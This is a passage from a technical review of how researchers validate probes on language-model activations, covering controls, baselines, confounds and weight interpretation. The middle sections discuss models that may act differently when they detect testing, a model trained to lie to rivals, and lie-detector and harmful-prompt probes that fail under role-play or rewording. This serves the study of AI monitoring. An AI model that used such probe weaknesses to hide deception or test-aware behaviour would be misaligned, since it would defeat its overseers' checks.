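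*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes detect only an activation's position in the model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict whether an activation from that reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any link between a label and its individual activation. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. They therefore detected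 something about the individual activations besides their position.

Descriptions of control tasks sometimes omit that the same random label assignments must recur in the held-out data. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every input gets an independent random label, even the most powerful probe scores at chance on held-out data, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained control probes with random labels or random activations on models from the Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Controls like these can reveal procedural mistakes, such as test data leaking into training, but they measure memorisation only if the random label assignments recur.

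Keeping related items in the same fold also stops the probe from benefiting from memorised labels. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does this with passages in one experiment, where a probe predicts which of nine sentences the researchers injected into a model's activations.

### Networks with random weights

An older control keeps the probe and the real labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. This network has learned nothing, so a probe's accuracy on it must come from the input, the architecture and the probe's own training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. With all the training data, the probe predicted parts of speech with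 96.9 per cent accuracy on their largest two-way language model and 93.8 per cent on an untrained network.

The untrained network did so well because it mixes information about neighbouring words into each activation, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from an activation, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. Zhang and Bowman then trained the part-of-speech probes on 1 per cent of the data. Accuracy fell only to 94.8 per cent on the language model, but in the same layer of the untrained network it fell to 74.5 per cent, which is below the 81.8 per cent that always choosing a word's most common tag would have scored. Training had made parts of speech much easier to learn from the activations, but this was hardly visible with the full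 dataset.

Random weights are a hard baseline to beat in recurrent networks, but they can be an easy one in a large transformer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained truth probes on statements about animals, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Four types of probe all reached an AUROC of 1.0, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when the same model had random weights. The paper concludes that simple probes cannot construct a truth direction by themselves, so the direction must come from pretraining.

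That conclusion is right but limited, because randomising all the weights also removes what the model had learned about individual words, such as which animals are alike. The gap between 0.5 and 1.0 therefore measures everything pretraining contributed, and an assessment of whether the statement is true may be only part of that.

Text-only classifiers, like those in *Represented but misread*, are another baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tests probes for moral distinctions throughout a language model's training. On its harder dataset, the probe must beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points at every stage. This tests whether the activations contain information beyond the vocabulary, though the probe could pass because the network encodes word order or general meaning.

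### How much effort does the probe need?

Zhang and Bowman had to reduce the training data before the difference between trained and untrained networks became clear, and Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their nonlinear probes to make them selective. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that automatically accounts for the amount of training data and the complexity of the probe. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If their shared probe gives the right label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a 50:50 guess.

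Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

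where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items. For a small invented example, take 1,000 true-or-false labels in four blocks, and assume that the probe gives every right label in a block the same probability. One set of labels follows a concept that is easy to read from the activations, and the other follows an arbitrary rule that the probe has to memorise.

| Labels sent | Easy concept: probability | Bits | Memorised rule: probability | Bits |
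|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.60 | 147.4 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44.4 | 0.95 | 44.4 |
| Total | | 207.0 | | 391.8 |

The two probes end up equally accurate, so a researcher who tested only the final probes would see no difference. The code for the memorised rule is nearly twice as long because its probe needed more examples to learn it.

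Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random tags took 515, although the accuracies were much closer, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7, but their code was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags, but the code for the random tags was longer with all ten.

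Code length also usually separated trained networks from random ones, but not always. Voita and Titov have a second version of the measure, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly. With that version on ELMo's second layer, labels for whether two phrases refer to the same thing took 56.8 kilobits with the trained network and 54.3 with the random one. Sending the labels in blocks instead took 55 kilobits with the trained network and 65 with the random one.

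Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that such a measure is necessary. They examined 17 standard datasets for predicting grammatical properties of words or phrases and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. In one part-of-speech dataset, 98 per cent of the test items had appeared in training with only one label, so a probe could get them right by memorising that label. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items from the test set, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from about 97 to 82 per cent on the language model BERT, and from about 62 to 17 per cent on a copy of BERT with random weights.

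An ordinary linear probe could therefore clearly distinguish the two networks once the repeated items were gone. But in one of the two datasets, a linear probe predicting whether two words in a sentence are grammatically linked still scored about 64 per cent on BERT and 63 on the random copy after filtering. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that for linear probes with many examples, the penalty for complexity is about the same whichever network the activations come from. Comparing code lengths then amounts to comparing how well the probes fit. They limit this criticism to such cases, and code length still seems useful when a researcher cannot identify or remove what repeats.

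### Is a better probe just a better measurement?

Selectivity and code length both favour probes that have to learn little. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restraining probes at all. If the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information activations contain about a label, the probe is a measuring instrument and should be as good as possible. Write $U(Y)$ for the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $C_q$ for the average number of bits per label that remain when probe $q$ makes the predictions. Then

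$$I(Y;H) \ge U(Y) - C_q.$$

The two sides differ by the probe's error, so the more accurately the probe estimates the probabilities, the closer the right-hand side is to the true amount of information. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that this is a "false dichotomy". A probe can learn to predict the labels of new examples only if the activations contain information about those labels.

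Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. It removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is a normal part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang cite the mistakes with "Systems" as a drawback of powerful probes, but Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more powerful probe made fewer mistakes overall.

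This is a valid argument about the amount of information, but we can learn little about the network from that amount, because the activations across a sentence cannot hold more information about the label than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this point and prove a version of it for BERT. They write that a perfect probe would provide insights about language and not about the representations.

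Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that real probes fall short of this ideal. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText to 0.39. But in Basque, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText left 0.29. A perfect probe should do at least as well on BERT as on fastText, because a BERT activation also determines which word it belongs to. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. Their measurements therefore also depended on how easily a probe could learn from the activations, and they recommend that future work define this "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

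The disagreement is smaller than the argument about powerful probes suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that a probe's loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well. This brings back Hewitt and Liang's distinction in terms of information theory. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed replacing control tasks with a comparison between the activations and a simplified version of them, such as word vectors without context. According to Belinkov, later work found the two approaches almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

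A powerful probe is still useful for finding information that a linear one would miss. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, would give to multiple-choice questions, using activations from while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85 per cent of the time. An attention probe, which combines activations from many token positions, was right 87.98 per cent of the time. But the attention probe's success doesn't show that the answer was easy to read at any one position, because the probe had learned which positions to combine.

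### What passing the controls establishes

If a linear truth probe learns from a few dozen statements, clearly beats both word counts and a network with random weights, and does badly on random labels that recur across folds, it would be unreasonable to say that the probe learned the concept by itself. The network's activations must have been arranged so that a simple rule separates the labels, which is a finding about what its training produced. This is a matter of degree, because even a linear probe has to learn its weights from examples, and none of these methods supplies a natural threshold at which a concept counts as the network's own. They also don't settle whether the label stands for truth or for something that accompanies it in the dataset. And like cross-validated accuracy, they don't examine the network's output, so passing them does not show that the network uses the concept.

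## Is the probe reading the concept or something that goes with it?

Even a probe that passes those controls may depend on a confound. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and the early-layer probes ranked negated statements backwards. They probably depended on a confound, since a probe that tracked whether the city is in the country would make the same error.

Random folds cannot expose a confound. Suppose some feature agrees with the label on a fraction $q$ of the dataset, and a probe depends on this feature alone. Random folds are samples of the same dataset, so the probe's accuracy is about $q$ on both the training folds and the test fold. On new data where the feature and the label agree on a fraction $q'$, its accuracy becomes $q'$. For the city statements, $q$ is 1 on the plain ones and $q'$ is 0 on the negated ones. Collecting more plain statements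 would not reveal the problem. A permutation test would not reveal it either, since shuffling the labels destroys their relation to both the concept and the confound. The researcher needs examples where the concept and the confound disagree. Without them, someone who later uses the probe to erase the concept from the activations may erase the confound instead.

### Being tested, or looking like a test

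A language model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which would make the test results a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, or deployment. Researchers call the ability to tell testing from deployment "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for it with 480 linear probes, one for each combination of a model's 80 layers and six training datasets. The basic method was to subtract the average activation on deployment prompts from the average on testing prompts. The controls were random directions and simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. These rule out some trivial explanations, but the probes could still be detecting format, since many test questions are multiple-choice questions or neat word problems, which users seldom write.

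To separate format from context, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a dataset with all four combinations of the two:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

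The usual training data for such a probe come from only two of these cells, the benchmark questions and the ordinary user requests. Devbunova trained one probe on this contrast and another on all four cells, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24, the probes labelled these percentages of prompts as evaluation:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User requests | Rewritten user requests |
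|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The probe with the usual training was nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it had trained on, but it also labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten user requests as evaluation. It was evidently responding to the layout of a benchmark question. Length doesn't explain the errors, because the benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the user requests, and Devbunova selected user requests with a matching distribution of lengths. Tone doesn't explain them either, because the probe still classified almost all the requests as deployment when they were rewritten in formal academic language with the same layout. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the error from between 55 and 70 per cent to about 94.

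It is less clear what the probe trained on all four cells had learned. Devbunova concludes that it learned the context. But it had trained on other rewritten requests, and the probe with the usual training had seen none, so the fall from 94.5 to 7.2 per cent is not a fair comparison. Also, only the two deployment cells come from ShareGPT. Since the test items were a random fifth of the same data, a probe could score well by recognising subjects typical of ShareGPT.

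The results on the MuTual lines make this more plausible. The first line of a dialogue, shown alone, gives little indication that anyone is testing the model, yet the probe labelled every one of them as evaluation. It labelled none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although these are collections of harmful requests written to test models. The experiment is strong evidence that the usual probe tracks format, but weak evidence that the repaired probe tracks evaluation. As Devbunova points out, it also doesn't show that the model lacks evaluation awareness.

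### One concept in 36 wordings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six prompts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary deployment, which makes 36 pairs. The text of the task was identical in every case. For each pair, Noël subtracted the model's average activation under the deployment wording from its average under the evaluation wording.

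The agreement between two such directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, built from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using more tasks would therefore make the estimate of a direction more precise, but the direction would still depend heavily on the wording. All the wordings shared 27 per cent of the variance in the directions, and most of the rest was specific to one evaluation wording or one deployment wording.

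The choice of wording also changed the conclusion about which models are more aware. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC on 400 other prompts was from 0.5 at the best layer, and correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. With the evaluation wording fixed, three different deployment wordings gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of wordings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slope for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so chance differences between prompts don't explain the spread. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends with model size, and both results lie within the range Noël got by changing the wording.

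The 400 scoring prompts have the same confound as Devbunova's usual contrast. The testing examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used these prompts to choose its best probe for each training dataset, which could favour probes sensitive to format.

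### Truth, the expected answer and the model's opinion

A probe trained to detect whether statements are true may instead detect how probable the text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of plain statements about cities and the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gave them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Training a probe on plain and negated statements together therefore makes it less likely to rely on the text's probability, or on any other feature whose relation to truth reverses between the two.

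Another confound is the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this confound with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Each prompt uses randomly chosen letters to stand for the two values, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

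If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same on every example. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The training labels for a truth probe and for an expected-answer probe are identical, so the two are literally the same probe. With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the true bit. Swapping the two labels reverses the ranking that the AUROC measures, so for any probe score $s$ and labels $y$,

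$$\mathrm{AUROC}(s,\,1-y) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}(s,\,y).$$

A truth probe that scores 0 with rivals is therefore also a perfect probe for the expected answer.

This is almost exactly what happened in Gemma-2-9B after training that rewarded it for playing the game well. The model lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which a researcher might have taken as a sign that the model was hiding the truth. But a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still linearly decodable. That probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model for deception might not have. It may also have detected only a copy of the bit, since the prompt states the bit.

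In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions about how to treat rivals. Under one of them, one probe trained on that instruction and another trained on a reference instruction were both 100 per cent accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit, while the reference probe had 0.986. Held-out accuracy did not show which probe would fail.

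A probe for correctness can also pick up the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer maths questions and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. For each model and subject, Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on incorrect answers from the average on correct ones, without using the model's judgements. Lu then tested each direction on the other subject. Because the judgements were usually accurate, the test used only the exceptions, comparing wrong answers that the model had judged correct with right answers that it had judged incorrect. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for that ordering from 0.567 to 0.874.

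Lu tested cases where the models gave confident judgements, and these don't show how common such conflicts are. The result is also a smaller problem for lie detection than for fact-checking, because someone looking for lies wants to know what the model believes. A confidently wrong model may have no information about the right answer for a probe to find. But the directions worked on a new subject while tracking something other than correctness, so successful transfer doesn't by itself identify the concept.

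### Lie detectors and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used role-play to test eight probes that had earlier been proposed as lie detectors. Three language models answered yes-or-no questions about facts, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of a character who rejects those facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The final dataset had 15 characters and 8,916 answers. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. This is only one possible definition, since the flat-earther is sincere within the role. A probe that followed the character's beliefs would fail the test without necessarily malfunctioning.

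Most of the probes did well at first. But every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt and every lie followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore tested the probes again with true answers and lies that all followed the character's prompt.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with a suspected confound:

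- In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to give another one.
- In the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but doesn't ask the model to express that belief.
- In the compliance test, the right answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer is either "(13)" or "[11]".

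These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the earlier probes, including one that the researchers adapted to a chat format, and for a new probe:

| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
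| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception, which is not in this table, ranked every pair backwards on the belief test. Developers train models to be honest, so von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models represent dishonesty and disobedience in similar ways.

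The new probe was trained on plain and negated statements, plus questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, because this training data was chosen to break those links. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because no role-play characters appeared in training. The three confounds cannot fully explain the earlier failures, though. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

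### Holding out whole groups

Creating examples that separate a concept from a confound takes work, and the researcher has to suspect the confound first. Grouped folds need less foresight, because the researcher only has to choose what to group by, such as template, topic or source.

The effect can be large. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. A classifier could identify the dataset from an activation in Llama-3.1-8B with 89 per cent accuracy. With random folds, the probe for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

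Part of such a drop may occur because the new dataset contains kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, which even a probe for the right concept might detect less accurately. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the whole drop. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the score, apparently because other features made up for them.

A small drop is also hard to interpret, because grouping by source exposes only confounds that differ between sources. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed five models for errors in variants of a set of problems. Keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This makes it unlikely that the probes had memorised individual problems, but the AUROC would also barely change if they relied on a sign of error common to all the problems. Similarly, if every evaluation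 dataset and no other dataset consists of multiple-choice questions, the format will still predict the label perfectly when each dataset is held out in turn.

The choice of groups to hold out can reverse the conclusion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-examined probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. With a random split, a probe on Llama-2-7B reached an $R^2$ of 0.88, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, $R^2$ fell below zero for every model and baseline. Success on the random split may therefore have depended largely on recognising familiar countries, since predicting each country's average coordinates would by itself give an $R^2$ of about 0.96. But a probe could fail on a held-out continent even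 if the model represented locations accurately, because the probe has to extend a linear rule to a part of the world for which it has no examples.

### New wordings and crossed factors

Researchers can check more directly whether a probe relies on a particular cue by rewriting the test items. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that distinguished malicious from harmless prompts with more than 98 per cent accuracy. They then had a language model replace the harmful content in malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37 per cent of the new prompts as harmless. When the researchers had these same prompts paraphrased, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had relied on the phrasing of malicious prompts in the training data.

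The probes also missed real attacks that were phrased differently. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on one collection of malicious prompts, recognised only 0.4 per cent of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. Missed attacks and false alarms are worth testing separately, because a probe could avoid either one entirely by giving every prompt the same label.

If a probe stays accurate after a researcher rewrites the text, it does not depend on the wording that changed, but it may still depend on features that the rewriting preserved, such as the topic. Rewriting can also add a new confound, like the accidental answers in Devbunova's data.

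Crossing the factors in the training data goes further. If each format occurs equally often with each context, format alone doesn't predict the label, so training doesn't favor a probe that relies on it. However, each additional two-way factor doubles the number of combinations, so five factors besides the concept need 64. Natural examples of some combinations may be hard to find, as free-form evaluation prompts were. Crossing also doesn't control for factors the researcher left out, so the source of the prompts could remain a confound after Devbunova had crossed format with context.

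### Baselines that use only the text

Text-only classifiers are also a useful baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only to the extent that it beats the best such baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment classifier based on activations beat one based on weighted counts of words and word pairs, with an AUROC of 0.97 versus 0.83. The paper attributes the difference to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

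A probe's margin over a baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) probed models for whether a moral question was about rules or consequences. Two classifiers based on word statistics were perfect on the original data but fell to 50 and 44 per cent on carefully rewritten questions, where the probe got 59 per cent. Compared with those classifiers, the activations seemed to contain extra information, but a short hand-made list of keywords beat the probe with 75 per cent.

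Barenholtz used the average of fixed word vectors as a stronger baseline than keywords. These vectors reflect which words tend to occur near each other in ordinary text, and averaging them discards word order. In distinguishing sentences that described pain from matched sentences that did not, keywords had an AUROC of 0.73, the averaged vectors had 0.85 to 0.88, and probes on 25 language models had 0.91 to 1.00. The averaged vectors could also identify emotions in stories by another language model that had been told never to name them, because the stories still contained words that usually accompany those names.

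A network may represent a concept even if a text baseline matches the probe's accuracy, because the dataset may be too easy to separate the concept from surface features of the text. A probe that beats the baseline may still have found a confound instead of the concept, since a network can compute confounds that surface features don't capture, such as whether an unfamiliar city belongs to a particular country.

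## What do a probe's weights show?

Researchers often examine the weights of a successful classifier to see how it works. Neuroscientists plot a linear classifier's weights on a picture of the brain to make a weight map, and many have assumed that voxels with large weights are strongly related to the task. Researchers who study language models seldom look at single weights, but they often treat the whole weight vector as the network's direction for a concept, as Poulis and colleagues do with their truth directions.

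*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a linear classifier can have large weights where there is no signal and small weights where there is one. In the paper's example, a surgeon who uses a weight map to decide where to cut might therefore cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. The same mathematics applies to any linear classifier, including a probe on a language model.

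### A weight that only removes noise

Their simplest example has two measurement channels, which could be two voxels or two of the numbers in an activation. One channel contains the signal of interest $s$ plus a strong distractor $d$, such as a heartbeat. The other contains only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights $(1, -1)$. The weights are equal in magnitude, although $x_2$ contains no signal. They show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

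The same thing can happen with measurements at different times. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may do best by comparing activity just after the stimulus with activity just before it. It will then have a large weight on the earlier interval, and someone reading the weights might conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how a signal produces the data, and a backward model recovers the signal from the data. With one signal, they are

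$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad \hat s = w \cdot x \quad \text{(backward)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is everything in the data that the signal does not explain. The vector $a$ is the pattern, which tells us how much each channel changes when the signal changes. The vector $w$ is the filter, which tells us how to combine the channels to estimate the signal. A linear probe is a backward model, so its weights are a filter. In the example with the heartbeat, the pattern is $(1, 0)$ and the filter is $(1, -1)$.

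A good filter has to amplify the signal and suppress noise, which here means everything else. For a truth probe, noise includes the topic and grammar of the statements. If the filter only had to amplify the signal, the best choice would be the pattern itself. To suppress noise too, it has to be as close to perpendicular as possible to the strongest sources of noise, and this usually turns it away from the pattern. Each weight therefore depends on both the signal and the noise, so it can be zero on a channel that contains the signal, or have the opposite sign to the pattern.

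Fortunately, we can compute the pattern from the filter. For one concept the derivation takes a few lines. Centre the data so that every channel averages zero, take the probe's output $\hat s = w \cdot x$, and look for a vector $a$ such that

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon, \qquad E[\varepsilon \hat s] = 0.$$

The condition on the right means that the leftover part is uncorrelated with the probe's output, so that $a\,\hat s$ captures all the variation that goes with it. Multiplying the first equation by $\hat s$ and averaging over the data gives

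$$E[x \hat s] = a\,E[\hat s^2].$$

Since $\hat s = x^\top w$, the left side equals $E[x x^\top] w = \Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of channels varies together. Dividing by $\sigma_{\hat s}^2$, the variance of the probe's output, gives the only possible solution:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat s}^2}.$$

With several concepts, the filters become the columns of a matrix $W$ and the patterns the columns of a matrix $A$. The same steps lead to the theorem that Haufe and colleagues proved:

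$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

For one concept the last factor is only a number, so the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$. We can check this on the example with the heartbeat. If the signal and the distractor are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

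which correctly puts the signal in the first channel alone.

### A useless channel with the larger weight

In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the channel without information gets twice the weight of the channel with it. The data come from two equally common classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. Both classes have a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance, and only their averages differ:

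$$\mu_{\pm} = \begin{pmatrix} \pm 1.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second channel, $x_2$, has the same average and the same spread in both classes, so on its own it tells us nothing about the class. For data like these, the best possible classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older relative of logistic regression. Its filter is the difference between the class averages, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within the classes:

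$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.1 \\ 14.3 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large weight on $x_2$ is useful because, within each class, $x_2$ tends to be low when $x_1$ is high. Adding $2x_2$ to $x_1$ therefore cancels some of the noise in $x_1$. The gap between the class averages remains 3, while the variance within each class falls from 1.02 to

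$$1.02 - 4(0.30) + 4(0.15) = 0.42.$$

The correlation with the label is 0.83 for $x_1$ alone and 0.92 for the filter's output. For $x_2$ alone it was 0.04 in the sample, though the exact value is 0. The filter would classify about 99 per cent of new examples correctly, compared with 93 per cent for $x_1$ alone.

To find the pattern, we need the covariance of the whole dataset. This is the covariance within the classes plus the variance due to the gap between them, which adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the first entry:

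$$\Sigma_x w \propto \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern is again right, and it points along the difference between the class averages. That holds for every LDA filter. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the averages and $\pi$ for the share of examples in one class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply the theorem to language models and get

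$$\Sigma_x \Sigma^{-1} \Delta = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\right)\Delta.$$

The bracket is only a number, so the pattern points along $\Delta$ whatever the noise looks like, whereas the filter changes with the noise.

### How often are weights misleading?

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal. They trained logistic regressions on these datasets. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. The patterns they computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. With or without a penalty, the classifiers had large weights in a region that contained the distractor but no signal. Those weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so repeating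 the experiment would not have exposed the mistake of taking them as evidence of signal.

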